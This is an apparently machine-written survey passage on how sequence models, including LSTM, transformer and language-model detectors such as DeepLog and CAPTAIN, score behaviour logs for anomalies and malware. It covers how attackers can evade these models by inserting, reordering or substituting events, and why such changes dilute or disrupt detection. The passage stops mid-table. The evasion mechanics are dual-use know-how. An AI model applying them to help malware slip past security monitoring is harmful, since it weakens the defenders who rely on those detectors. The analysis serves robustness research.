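# Adversarial robustness of sequence models that detect anomalies and malware in behaviour logs

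## How sequence models score behaviour logs

A behaviour log is the time-ordered sequence of events that a monitoring tool records while a program or a whole system runs. Each event is a system call (a program's request to the core of the operating system, for example to open a file), an API call (a call to a function that the operating system or a software library offers), or a log message of a particular type. Security teams train neural networks on these sequences to flag malicious programs and abnormal systems. A network is adversarially robust to the extent that its classifications stay correct when someone deliberately arranges the sequence to mislead it. This robustness depends in large part on how the network turns a log into a score.

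Detecting anomalies and malware in behaviour logs is part of intrusion detection, which *Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines as monitoring and analysing the events in a computer or network for signs of an intrusion. Host-based systems analyse events inside a single machine, while network-based systems analyse traffic between machines and cope badly with encryption. Host-based systems avoid that problem because the host decrypts the data itself, but their collecting software has to fit each operating system. Windows offers Event Tracing for Windows, and Linux has the audit daemon auditd and several newer tools that use eBPF, a kernel facility for observing a running system. Malware analysts also run suspicious files in a sandbox, an isolated machine, and record the API calls. They can instead disassemble a file to extract a list of API calls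 without running it, but *A Contemporary Survey of Large Language Model Assisted Program Analysis* (2025) classes that as static analysis, and the result is not a behaviour log.

### From log to model input

System calls and API calls already have names, but log messages are free text containing numbers and identifiers, so a parser first has to separate the constant part of each message from the variable part. In an example from *DeepLog* (2017), the message "Took 10 seconds to build instance." becomes the event type "Took * seconds to build instance." *A Comprehensive Study of Machine Learning Techniques for Log-Based Anomaly Detection* (2023) calls the sequence of event types, without the times and values, an execution path.

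The model's vocabulary is the set of distinct event types. It is finite because a program contains a fixed number of statements that print log messages, and it is often small. Du and colleagues worked with 29 event types in a log from HDFS, a distributed storage system. *Log-based Anomaly Detection of Enterprise Software* (Wijesinghe and Hemmati, 2023) reports 53 in a public HDFS log of almost the same length, using the Drain parser, so the vocabulary depends partly on the parser.

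A window is a fixed-length stretch of the log that the model scores as one input. Windows usually slide, so the tool scores events 1 to 10, then 2 to 11, and so on. If every message carries an identifier, such as the storage block it concerns, the tool can instead group all events with the same identifier into a session, which separates tasks that ran at the same time. Le and Zhang (2022) point out in *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* that window length is hard to choose, because an anomaly can spread over several short windows and a long window can contain several anomalies.

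Each event type must then be converted to numbers. The simplest method is a one-hot vector, which represents the i-th of n event types as a list of n numbers with a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. An embedding instead represents each type as a list of real numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the network, so event types with similar roles tend to end up with similar lists. Some detectors build the embedding from language. LogRobust, one of five models that Le and Zhang tested, combines pre-trained vectors for the words in a log message, which places a reworded message close to the old one. For API calls, *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025) describes a detector in which GPT-4 writes an explanation of each call and BERT, an earlier language model, converts it into a vector.

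### The networks

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the window one event at a time and carries a state vector from step to step. Learned gates control how much of the old state is kept, how much the new event changes it and what the network passes on, so an early event can still affect the result many steps later. A convolutional network slides small filters along the embedded sequence. Each filter responds to a short pattern of neighbouring events, and a pooling layer keeps the strongest response wherever it occurred in the window.

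Transformers use attention. For each event, the network computes weights for the other events in the window and uses them to combine those events' vectors, so two events can interact directly however far apart they are. BERT-style transformers use context from both sides of an event, while GPT-style ones use only earlier events, which suits them to predicting the next one.

An autoencoder compresses its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. A network trained only on normal windows learns to reconstruct them well, so the reconstruction error can serve as the anomaly score, with a large error suggesting an anomaly. The term refers to the training task, and the layers may be recurrent, convolutional or transformer.

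### Next-event detectors and the top-k rule

The type of output the network learns to produce matters more to an attacker than which of these designs it uses. A next-event detector trains on normal logs and raises an alarm when the next event is not among those it predicted. DeepLog, an LSTM system by Du and colleagues, is the usual example.

DeepLog predicts the event mₜ at position t from the h events before it. Given the window (mₜ₋ₕ, …, mₜ₋₁), it outputs the probability Pr(mₜ = e | mₜ₋ₕ, …, mₜ₋₁) for every event type e in the vocabulary. Training splits normal logs into pairs, each a window and the event that followed it, and minimises the cross-entropy loss. For one pair, this loss is −log of the probability that the network gave to the actual next event.

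A healthy system often has several legitimate next steps. After a program tries to connect to a host, for example, the next log entry may show that it is still waiting or that it has connected. DeepLog therefore ranks all event types by predicted probability and accepts the observed event if it is among the top g. By default, Du and colleagues set g = 9 and predict from the previous h = 10 events.

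This example uses invented probabilities and a vocabulary of six event types, A to F, with h = 3 and k = 2. The log is A, B, C, E, D, F. The first three events fill the first window, so the model predicts only the last three.

| Window | Predicted probabilities, in order | Observed event | Rank | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | D 0.40, E 0.30, A 0.25, B 0.03, C 0.01, F 0.01 | E | 2 | normal |
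| B, C, E | D 0.95, A 0.02, E 0.01, F 0.01, B 0.005, C 0.005 | D | 1 | normal |
| C, E, D | A 0.70, B 0.20, C 0.06, F 0.02, D 0.01, E 0.01 | F | 4 | alarm |

At k = 1, the first row would also raise an alarm, and at k = 4 the whole log would pass. Because the rule uses only rank, it would accept event A in the second row, where its probability is 0.02, but reject it in the first row, where its probability is 0.25.

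In DeepLog, Du and colleagues call a session abnormal as soon as one event fails the test. *LogGPT* (2023), which presents a later detector, says DeepLog raises an alarm only after several events in a sequence fail. Anyone comparing published results has to check which version the experimenters ran.

A larger k reduces false alarms but misses more anomalies. On the HDFS log, DeepLog's top prediction matched 88.9 per cent of normal events, and its top five included 99.8 per cent. The remaining 0.2 per cent still amounts to about 22,000 false alarms among 11 million normal events. DeepLog missed one abnormal session at k = 5 and 619 at the default k = 9, where it also wrongly flagged 833 of 553,366 normal sessions. Because the log has only 29 event types, k = 9 lets nearly a third of them pass at every step.

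It is unclear how much of this performance depends on the neural network. A simple frequency table that predicts each event from the one before it came close on the same data, missing 739 abnormal sessions and wrongly flagging 1,360 normal ones. Much of the information in HDFS seems to lie in which event directly follows which.

DeepLog's second component uses a separate LSTM for each event type to check elapsed times and the values inside messages. Both components depend on Du and colleagues' assumption that an attacker can neither tamper with the log nor modify the system's source code to change what it records. This assumption is reasonable for a data centre's own software but much less so for malware, because the malware's author writes its source code.

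### Supervised sequence classifiers

A supervised sequence classifier learns from sequences labelled benign or malicious. It makes no prediction about single events, but outputs one score for the whole input, typically the probability that the sequence is malicious, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Most work on malware uses this kind of classifier. Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach*, describe one detector that turns each system call into a sentence and classifies the result with an LSTM, and another that combines an LSTM with a transformer to capture both local order and long-range dependence. API-MalDetect, which *Delphi Scanner* (2026) cites as an example for long API traces, feeds a language-style encoding to convolutional and recurrent layers.

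The main weakness of classifiers is that they need labelled examples. Du and colleagues argue that abnormal log entries are hard to obtain and that a classifier may miss any type of anomaly absent from its training set. *Improving Router Security using BERT* (2026) similarly favours unsupervised detection on system calls because it is better suited to previously unknown or stealthy attacks. However, a classifier with good labels learns the distinction the defender cares about, whereas a next-event detector learns only what usually happens.

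### Precision, recall and false alarms

Comparing the two kinds of detector takes a few standard measures. On a labelled test set, true positives (TP) are malicious sequences that the detector flags and false negatives (FN) are those it misses; false positives (FP) are benign sequences that it flags and true negatives (TN) are those it passes. Then:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are correct;
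- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of malicious sequences that the detector catches;
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two;
- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign sequences that it wrongly flags.

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 sequences, 50 of them malicious, and the detector flags 40 malicious and 19 benign ones. Precision is 40/59, or 0.68, and recall is 40/50, or 0.80. F1 is 0.73 and the false-positive rate is 19/950, or 2 per cent. If the same detector is tested on the same 50 malicious sequences among 9,950 benign ones, with recall and the false-positive rate unchanged, it raises 199 false alarms, precision drops to 0.17 and F1 drops to 0.28. An F1 score therefore means little without the proportion of malicious sequences in the test set.

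F1 can also overstate a detector's performance when anomalous windows outnumber normal ones. On logs from the Spirit supercomputer, where this is the case, Le and Zhang measured an F1 of 0.929 for DeepLog even though it flagged 61 per cent of the normal windows. They recommend reporting specificity, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate, alongside the usual scores.

Their experiments also show how much a score depends on the test procedure. With one-hour windows from another supercomputer, Blue Gene/L, DeepLog reached an F1 of 0.927 when they assigned windows to training and test sets at random. When all the training data came before all the test data, as it must in practice, F1 fell to 0.426. Random assignment had put event types that first appear later in the log into the training set. Without them, DeepLog treats every new event type as an anomaly. LogRobust, a supervised classifier,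 fell only from 0.981 to 0.967, but it had learned from 496 labelled anomalous windows from the same machine, and a defender who faces a new malware family has nothing comparable. Window length also affects the score. LogAnomaly, a next-event detector like DeepLog, scored 0.43 on Blue Gene/L with half-hour windows and 0.24 with windows of 20 messages.

### An anomaly is not the same as malware

In Le and Zhang's datasets, as in the enterprise logs of Wijesinghe and Hemmati, the anomalies are mostly faults, such as failed writes, crashed components and requests that never finish. A next-event detector flags unfamiliar sequences whatever their cause, and often they are new but harmless. When Du and colleagues trained DeepLog on the first 1 per cent of the Blue Gene/L log, its false-positive rate on the rest was 40.1 per cent. The rate fell to 1.7 per cent when they simulated an operator who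 reported each false alarm so that the model could be updated.

An attacker who spreads activity over time, or uses only legitimate operations, may produce no event that looks unusual by itself. Henshaw and Karmakar (2026), in *From Noise to Signal*, observe that a statistical deviation does not directly show whether the behaviour behind it is malicious, and that malicious behaviour can occur without an abrupt deviation.

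In DeepLog's own security trial, which used a public set of network security logs, the model detected five of six suspicious activities and missed the first appearance of an undocumented computer. Four of the five detections came from the log of an intrusion detection system. Another security tool had therefore already recorded something suspicious in those cases, which makes the trial weaker evidence than the detection count may suggest.

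A supervised sequence classifier has the opposite limitation, since it raises an alarm when a log resembles the malicious examples in its training set. To evade it, an attacker's activity has to look unlike known malware, or like benign software, whereas evading a next-event detector requires looking routine.

### Language models on logs

The use of large language models in this work has grown quickly. Ma, Yang and Chen (2026), in *LLM4Log*, identified 145 papers from 2020 to 2025 that apply transformer language models to software logs. About two thirds of the work they reviewed concerns anomaly detection or parsing, and most of the papers date from 2024 or 2025. The risks they list include running cost, delay and hallucinated output.

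One approach carries the idea behind DeepLog down from event types to pieces of text. CAPTAIN, the system that Otsu, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heavy Log Curation*, propose, fine-tunes a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on benign log entries. It splits an entry x into T tokens (words or word fragments) and computes the entry's perplexity given a context c:

PPL(x | c) = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, c) )

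Here q is the probability that the model gives to each token, and the sum runs over all T tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A second network condenses earlier log entries into the context c. A filter smooths the scores over time, and CAPTAIN flags entries that score above a threshold. CAPTAIN does not need a parser to reduce the messages to a fixed vocabulary.

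Otsu and colleagues tested CAPTAIN on ATLAS, a collection of logs from ten simulated attacks. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random malicious entry scores higher than a random benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On lightly processed logs, CAPTAIN averaged 0.93 and an earlier system, AIRTAG, averaged 0.68. While reproducing AIRTAG, Otsu and colleagues found that its published training and test files still contained the markers that distinguish malicious entries from benign ones, and they removed these markers.

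Their averages also need correcting, because they replaced any AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus its value, which a defender could not do without the true labels. Undoing this gives averages of about 0.88 for CAPTAIN and 0.64 for AIRTAG, so the gap remains. Adding earlier entries as context helped less than one might expect of a sequence model. Average AUC before smoothing was 0.866 with no earlier entries, 0.886 with one and 0.871 with nine. Much of the signal in ATLAS probably comes from the wording of single entries, since every malicious entry contains one of three telltale strings.

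Other researchers simply prompt a general-purpose model. Henshaw and Karmakar gave three such models written descriptions of 75 login scenarios, with a list of behavioural cues and a severity scale. Llama 3.1 8B reached a recall of 88.2 per cent and an F1 of 91.8 per cent, while Wazuh, a widely deployed rule-based monitor, missed 68.6 per cent of the anomalies. The percentages imply that 51 scenarios were anomalous and 24 were normal, and that Llama wrongly flagged two of the normal ones, a false-positive rate of about 8 per cent. Anomalies are far rarer on a working network than in this test set. GPT-OSS 20B, another of the three models, returned a correctly formatted response for only five of the 20 borderline anomalies in the main run.

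## What an attacker can change in a behaviour log

A robust detector has to catch a malicious program in every version that its author could put into use, while the author needs only one version that passes. An exact statement of this starts from x = (x₁, …, xₙ), the sequence of events that the malicious program produces. F(x) is the set of feasible changes to x, meaning the sequences that a running program could produce while still doing what the attacker wants, and x itself is a member. A cost c(x, x′) measures how far a changed sequence x′ is from x, and a budget b limits that cost. The detector D is robust at x if:

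D(x′) = malicious for every x′ in F(x) with c(x, x′) ≤ b

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) defines robustness without a budget for detectors that examine program files. Given a set M of transformations available to the attacker, a detector is robust if applying them can never turn a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one. The definition carries over to behaviour logs because it refers only to programs and verdicts. However, a detector that never raises an alarm satisfies it, because the definition applies only to programs first judged malicious. A detector that flags everything also satisfies it. The version above excludes the detector that never raises an alarm, since x belongs to F(x), but still admits the one that flags everything, so a robustness figure needs to be reported with a false-positive rate.

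Both definitions cover only changes that make malicious programs look benign. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2019), in *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks*, ignore changes that make benign programs look malicious because they think these make no sense in practice. An attacker might still want to overwhelm analysts with false alarms. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *NLLog*, note that intruders stay in a system longer when low-value alerts obscure the critical ones. These false alarms don't change how the detector classifies the malicious program, so they are a separate problem from evasion.

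### Counting the changes

An attacker can insert, delete, substitute or reorder events. The edit distance between two sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023), a study of sequence classifiers tested on the bytes of program files, uses this distance to define the set of sequences within r edits of an original sequence x. It also allows narrower versions in which the attacker can use only some of the three operations. Reordering is not a separate operation, so it counts as the smallest number of allowed edits that gives the same result.

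The injection rate is the number of inserted events divided by the length of the original sequence. The table applies both measures to the abstract sequence A, B, C, D, E.

| Change | Result | Edit distance | Injection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert X and Y | A, B, X, C, D, Y, E | 2 | 40% |
| Delete C | A, B, D, E | 1 | 0% |
| Substitute X for C | A, B, X, D, E | 1 | 0% |
| Swap B and C | A, C, B, D, E | 2 | 0% |
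| Move A to the end | B, C, D, E, A | 2 | 0% |
| Reverse the sequence | E, D, C, B, A | 4 | 0% |

If the attacker only inserts events, the edit distance equals the injection rate times the sequence length n. A 40 per cent rate therefore means 4 edits in a ten-event window and 4,000 in a log of 10,000 events. A certified radius is the edit distance within which the model's decision provably cannot change, so comparing it with an experiment that reports injection rates requires the sequence length.

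Zhan and colleagues limit the attacker to a maximum injection rate and test rates of up to 40 per cent. The one altered sequence they print is outside that range, because it adds three events to an original five.

The number of edits also depends on whether they are counted in the log or in the window. If an attacker inserts X before A, B, C, D, E, a five-event window starting at X contains X, A, B, C, D. This changes the log by one edit but the window by two, because the window also loses E. A position-by-position comparison would find all five places different. Huang and colleagues criticise the distance measures common in image research for excluding sequences that are even slightly misaligned.

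### What makes a change feasible

Research on adversarial examples began with images, where an attacker can alter many pixels slightly without a person noticing. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of a fraudulent email that carries a bank's logo. The sender can alter the logo to confuse a spam filter, but only slightly, or the recipient will notice. Victims of malware never look at the program's contents, so the size of a change matters little to the attacker as long as the program still works.

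Events in a behaviour log are discrete, so an attacker cannot change one slightly, as they could brighten a pixel in an image. More importantly, an attacker can edit an image directly, but a behaviour log is produced by running a program, so changing the log requires changing what the program does.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, separate real objects such as programs, which form the problem space, from the numerical vectors that the model reads, which form the feature space. For software, there is usually no direct way back from a vector to a program. An attacker might calculate a sequence that would pass the detector and find that no working program produces it. They set out four constraints on a realistic attack, and each has a counterpart in behaviour logs:

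- Available transformations are the changes that the attacker can make at all. Some attackers can only add events.
- Preserved semantics means that the program must still do its job. No procedure can decide for all programs whether two of them behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this by a set of tests that both versions must pass.
- Plausibility means that a person who inspects the result finds nothing odd. Long runs of pointless events in a log might fail this test.
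- Robustness to preprocessing means that the change survives any filtering before the model. A tool that merges repeated events, for example, would undo some insertions.

Deleting an event is risky because the program may need it. Zhan and colleagues therefore allow their attacker only to insert events or to replace existing ones with events that have a similar function. Reordering has to respect dependencies. A program can read a file only after opening it, because reading uses the handle that opening returned, but it can usually swap two operations on unrelated files. Insertions have dependencies too. An added read requires an open file, so adding one event may require adding others.

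Banning all deletion is a simplification, because an attacker with the source code might be able to do the same work with fewer events. Gimenez and colleagues draw a similar distinction for program files. Off-the-shelf tools can add material to a file automatically, but some removals require the source code, which a customer of malware-as-a-service (malware that its developers rent or sell to other criminals) may not have. F(x) therefore depends on the attacker as well as the program.

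Experiments do not always show that a working program could produce their altered sequences. Zhan and colleagues insert generated events at random positions in recorded sequences. They keep the original events in place to preserve the malware's function, but report no test in which a working program produced the altered log. If a detector fails only on sequences that no program could produce, an attacker cannot exploit the failure. A proof that covers every sequence within r edits avoids this problem because it includes all the feasible ones, but it may require more robustness than the defender needs.

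Researchers also disagree about whether a budget is realistic. Gimenez and colleagues object to defences that assume small changes, because malware authors have no reason to keep their changes small. Huang and colleagues defend edit distance as a reasonable proxy for the attacker's effort, since attacks that alter a file step by step make more edits the longer they run. In a behaviour log, each inserted event adds to the program's running time, but the increase will often be minor. It is safer to read a budget as the range over which a result holds than as a limit on what attackers will do.

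### Tampering with the log

After a feasible change, the log still accurately records what the program did. If an intruder can tamper with the log itself, the constraints on F(x) no longer apply, because the intruder can perform an action and then erase the evidence. Tampering usually requires administrator rights or control of the logging software, whereas any program can change its own behaviour.

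Designers of detectors generally rely on other protections to deal with tampering. Zhan and colleagues assume that attackers cannot edit the log because the monitoring tool generates it by tracing execution. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025), which presents an intrusion detector built on large language models, makes the same assumption about host logs. It acknowledges that advanced attackers might still edit these logs and recommends tamper-evident logging. Such logging makes later alterations detectable, for example by storing a cryptographic digest of each record in the next one.

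Ndichu and colleagues describe in more detail what an attacker can and cannot do against their detector, NLLog, which rewrites log messages as plain sentences before classifying them. They assume an attacker who can trigger any message that normal use of the system could produce, and can choose the variable values in it, such as file names. The attacker cannot change the fixed wording of messages, switch off logging or modify the model. Choosing a different file name changes the text of a message but, if the parser works correctly, does not change its event type.

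"Injection" can refer to either side of this boundary. The injection rate defined above counts events that the program really caused. Ndichu and colleagues also mention attackers who inject fabricated message templates, which amounts to forging the record. They exclude both this and the suppression of logging.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture and weights and can calculate how a change would affect its output. An attacker with query access can only submit samples and observe the result, which may be a score or just a verdict. An attacker without any access has to prepare changes, perhaps against a substitute model, and hope that they also work on the real detector.

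Terms for an attacker's level of knowledge vary. Gimenez and colleagues use "black-box" for attackers who see only the detector's output. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, 2025) provides a standard taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A presentation by Vassilev lists a grey-box level, which usually means the attacker has partial knowledge of the model.

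Published threat models differ widely in what the attacker knows and can do. Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model, the defence and its source of randomness, and who has unlimited computing power. Rosenberg and colleagues give the attacker full access to the trained detector and unlimited queries. They also include adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack around it. Zhan and colleagues allow only queries, on the grounds that vendors protect the details of their models.

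That last assumption is risky for a product that runs on customers' machines, because malware authors can obtain it too. A defence that stops a fully informed attacker also stops a less informed one with the same feasible changes and budget, but stopping an uninformed attacker is weak evidence that it will stop an informed one.

Zhan and colleagues run a weaker attack than their threat model permits. Their published procedure inserts generated events until it reaches the maximum injection rate, without using the detector. The attack needs examples of normal behaviour to train the generator, which they took from one half of their dataset while training the detectors on the other half. The attacker therefore has no access to the model but has data very similar to its training data. Such data may be harder to get for a next-event detector trained on one organisation's private logs than for a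 classifier trained on public collections.

### Evasion, poisoning and natural log change

An attacker can change either the sequence that a fixed model scores, which is evasion, or the data from which the model learns, which is poisoning. Poisoning may later let an unaltered malicious sequence pass. NIST (2025) treats the two as separate classes of attack. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an attacker who has full access to the trained model but no influence over it. This attacker can only attempt evasion.

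An intruder's activity in a behaviour log can both evade a detector and poison its training data. Detectors need retraining as normal behaviour changes, and events that an intruder causes today may end up in the next training set. Ndichu and colleagues tested evasion and poisoning separately on the NLLog detector. For evasion, they added benign messages to anomalous sessions in the test set. For poisoning, they left those sessions unchanged and contaminated only the text from which NLLog calculates how rare each word is. The poisoning reduced F1 from 99.81 to 99.79 per cent on the HDFS log and from 97.72 to 97.51 per cent on the Blue Gene/L log. These small losses are weak evidence of how much damage poisoned training sequences or labels would do. NLLog also ignores the order of events within a session, so the result does not transfer directly to sequence models.

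Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, identify a case between evasion and poisoning. Some detectors build their vocabulary partly from the unlabelled logs they will later score. An attacker who influences those logs could change how the model represents events before scoring begins, without altering any labels.

Natural log change comes from software updates, parsing errors or different workloads rather than from an attacker. Xiao and colleagues trained on the first 70 per cent of the Blue Gene/L log, in which their parser found 1,524 event types. Another 1,222 appeared only in the remaining 30 per cent, and 55.5 per cent of the anomalous windows there contained at least one of them. The messages for 418 of the new types shared no words with the earlier vocabulary. New event types like these caused DeepLog's drop in F1 on the same log,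 although nobody had tried to mislead it.

In one experiment, Zhan and colleagues train on Android apps from one year, test on apps from later years and treat the later logs as "perturbed" data, because artificial samples may not represent real attacks. This concern is reasonable, since real malware authors adapt. But the later samples are not altered versions of identified originals, so there is no original log x from which to measure an edit distance or injection rate. The experiment also cannot separate deliberate evasion from ordinary software development, so it is best understood as a test of natural log change with an unknown amount of evasion mixed in.

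### Hard cases

Suppose one process produces events A, B, C and another produces D, E, and the monitoring tool writes both to a single log. Each process's events stay in order, but the two sequences can interleave in ten ways, depending on timing. Two of these logs, ABCDE and DEABC, are four edits apart although neither program has changed. If the order is due to chance, the difference is natural variation, even though it requires a larger edit budget than many deliberate attacks. F(x) must therefore include every log that the same programs could produce on different runs. Keeping a separate log for each process removes the variation in this example, but also removes any evidence that appears only when the two processes are viewed together.

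Software updates can also change a log. If an update adds ten events to a log of 100, the edit distance is 10 and the injection rate is 10 per cent, the same as if an attacker had inserted them, because neither measure depends on intent. If the program is benign, the definition of robustness does not apply to it, and an alarm is a false positive. If the program is malware and still does what the attacker wants, the new sequence belongs to F(x) whatever the reason for the update, and a robust detector should flag it if it falls within the budget. Retraining on logs recorded after the update also gives any intruder active at the time an opportunity to poison the training data.

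Harmless programs that resemble malware limit how robust a detector can be. Backup software, for example, may read and rewrite thousands of files, much as ransomware does. If its sequence y is in F(x) for some malicious x and within the budget, a detector that is robust at x must flag y. A model that reads only event types can avoid this false alarm only by giving up some robustness.

Inserting three events turns the malicious sequence A, B, C into the benign sequence A, D, B, D, E, C, at an injection rate of 100 per cent. A budget of 40 per cent permits only one insertion here, so the detector can accept the benign sequence and still be robust. If any insertion were feasible and there were no budget, a robust detector would have to flag every log that contains A, B and C in that order. A long benign log will often contain a short sequence of common events by chance, so a budget is useful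 in practice even if real attackers do not respect it. The defender can also give the model more information, such as which files and users are involved, so that it can tell the two programs apart.

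## Why inserted and reordered events mislead the models

A sequence model scores each event in the context of others, so one inserted event also changes how the model treats its neighbours. Depending on the design, the effect stops after a few events or reaches the whole input. Insertions tend to register as further irregularities in a next-event detector, but they usually dilute the malicious signal in a supervised sequence classifier.

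### Next-event detectors

A next-event detector with a window of h = 3 predicts each event from the three events before it. For the log A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H, I, the table lists the window before each event in the original log and in two altered versions.

| Event to predict | Original log | X inserted between D and E | D and E swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | A, B, C | A, B, C | B, C, E |
| X | – | B, C, D | – |
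| E | B, C, D | C, D, X | A, B, C |
| F | C, D, E | D, X, E | C, E, D |
| G | D, E, F | X, E, F | E, D, F |
| H | E, F, G | E, F, G | D, F, G |
| I | F, G, H | F, G, H | F, G, H |

The insertion affects four predictions, the new one for X and those for E, F and G, whose windows now contain X. The swap affects five predictions, those for D through H.

If a detector predicts each event from the previous h events, one insertion disturbs up to h + 1 predictions, because the detector must predict the new event and then use it as context for the next h. Swapping two neighbouring events disturbs up to h + 2 predictions, those for the two swapped events and the h events after them. A substitution disturbs up to h + 1 and a deletion up to h. At DeepLog's default of h = 10, an insertion disturbs up to 11 predictions and a swap up to 12. The simple frequency table that came close to DeepLog on the HDFS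 log uses only the previous event, so an insertion disturbs up to 2 of its predictions and a swap up to 3.

With h = 10, inserting one event after every ten (an injection rate of 10 per cent) is enough to disturb every prediction after the first insertion.

A disturbed prediction can still pass the top-k test, because the observed event may remain among the top k. Suppose that each disturbed prediction has a 5 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 11 fails is then 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43 per cent. If one failure is enough to flag a session, as in the version of DeepLog that Du and colleagues describe, a single insertion would often raise an alarm in a log that previously passed. Harmless differences in timing can cause false alarms in the same way.

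An insertion can also hide an event that would otherwise fail the test, if the new window makes that event more probable. But each insertion affects the predictions of only the next h original events, so if a malicious log contains five failures at least h events apart, the attacker needs at least five insertions to hide them all. The inserted events must also pass the test. An event type that never occurred in the training data is likely to rank low whatever comes before it.

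Some detectors use context from both sides of an event, so an insertion can disturb every prediction in the sequence. *ContraLog* (Dietz, Klede and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector of this kind, trained only on normal logs. It converts each message into a vector, hides the vectors one at a time and predicts each from the rest of the sequence. An event's context score is 1 minus the similarity between the predicted vector and the real one.

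One experiment tested how changes to 2,500 normal sessions from the HDFS log affected their anomaly scores. Moving one message by one position usually left the score low, but moving some messages raised it sharply. Inserting, duplicating or deleting a single message raised the average score considerably. Placing a duplicate directly after the original raised it slightly less than placing it at a random position.

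The structure of the HDFS log probably explains much of this. A typical normal session copies a block of data to three machines, so several message types occur exactly three times and a fourth occurrence stands out. Some of the inserted messages may also have been suspicious on their own, since Dietz and colleagues drew them from a test set in which half the sequences were abnormal. Every altered session was originally normal, so the experiment shows that insertions can cause alarms but does not measure how often they prevent them.

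### Dilution in classifiers

Whether inserted events can dilute a malicious signal depends on how the model combines information across events. Suppose a model scores each event from 0 to 1, and ten malicious events score 0.8 each. If the attacker inserts ten events that score 0.1, the average falls from 0.8 to (10 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.1) / 20 = 0.45. A detector that raises an alarm above 0.5 now misses the sequence if it averages the scores, but still catches it if it uses the maximum, which remains 0.8.

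More generally, if the original events average a, the inserted ones average b and the injection rate is r, the new average is:

(a + r × b) / (1 + r)

In the example, an injection rate of 40 per cent would lower the average only to 0.6. The average drops below a threshold t once r exceeds (a − t) / (t − b), which is 75 per cent here. This calculation treats the original scores as fixed, but in a real sequence model the inserted events can raise or lower the scores of their neighbours.

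ContraLog uses the maximum and the mean of its context scores, and measures how far each lies in either direction from its median on normal sequences. Padding that pushes the mean unusually low can thus contribute to an alarm. However, context scores can miss a sequence that consists of one message repeated many times, because the model can predict a hidden copy from the others even if that message never occurred in training. Dietz and colleagues therefore add a score that ignores context and measures how far each message's vector lies from the nearest vector in a sample of normal training data.

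A supervised network does not usually average explicit event scores, but each of the common designs has some form of dilution:

- If an LSTM kept 90 per cent of its old state at each step, ten inserted events would reduce an earlier event's contribution to 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, of its previous size. In a trained LSTM the gates depend on the events, so an important event may fade more slowly than this or be overwritten sooner.
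- A transformer's attention weights add up to 1, so inserted events take a share from the others. If 100 events have equal weights, inserting 40 more cuts each original weight by 29 per cent. Learned attention can soften the loss. If one malicious event has an attention score 4 points above the rest, its weight falls from 0.36 to 0.28, or by 21 per cent. Where the network encodes positions, an insertion also changes the position of every later event.
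- A convolutional filter covers a stretch of w neighbouring events. An insertion in the middle of the sequence breaks up w − 1 of the original stretches and creates w new ones. Pooling preserves strong responses to the stretches that remain intact, but later layers may treat the new ones as evidence that the program is benign.
- An autoencoder's anomaly score is commonly the average reconstruction error over the window. Inserted events that are easy to reconstruct lower this average, unless their presence makes the original events harder to reconstruct.

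These mechanisms make dilution likely but not certain. An inserted event that mostly occurs in malware would raise a classifier's score.

### Related events in separate windows

Insertions also push related events apart, which matters when the model scores fixed-length windows separately. At an injection rate of 40 per cent, a log of 100 events grows to 140. With non-overlapping windows of ten events, the log then fills 14 windows instead of 10, and each contains about seven original events on average.

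Suppose a model processes a log in windows of ten events and recognises a malicious action from a group of five consecutive events. The group can start at any of the ten positions in a window but fits inside that window from only six of them, so a single window contains the whole group 60 per cent of the time. If an attacker inserts two events within the group, it spans seven positions and fits only 40 per cent of the time. The chance that a group spanning s events fits in a window of w events is (w − s + 1) / w, where s is at most w.

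Sliding windows help, because some window contains the whole group as long as the group spans no more than w events. With a step of one event, six windows contain the original group and four contain the stretched one. But eight related events with three insertions among them span 11 positions, so no ten-event window can contain them all.

A longer window would hold malicious events that insertions have spread apart, but it also brings in more unrelated events. Five malicious events make up half of a ten-event window but a twentieth of a 100-event one. *Failure Identification from Unstable Log Data using Deep Learning* (2022) grouped events into time windows of increasing length and tested a detector called CLog alongside DeepLog and a statistical method. Detection worsened as the windows grew, and the decline coincided with higher entropy, meaning less predictable event sequences.

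A model's maximum input length also limits which anomalies it can detect. ContraLog accepts at most 64 messages in its HDFS configuration and 256 in its configuration for supercomputer logs. Dietz and colleagues acknowledge that ContraLog cannot detect an anomaly that becomes apparent only over a longer sequence.

### Random insertion against four undefended models

Zhan and colleagues measured the combined effect on API-call logs from Android apps in the 2019 part of the AndroCT dataset. They applied the random-insertion attack described earlier to four models with no specific defence, at injection rates from 0 to 40 per cent.

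| Model | Recall at 0% | Recall at 20% | Recall at 40% | Precision at 0% | Precision at 40% | F1 at 0% | F1 at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.992 | 0.797 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.753 |
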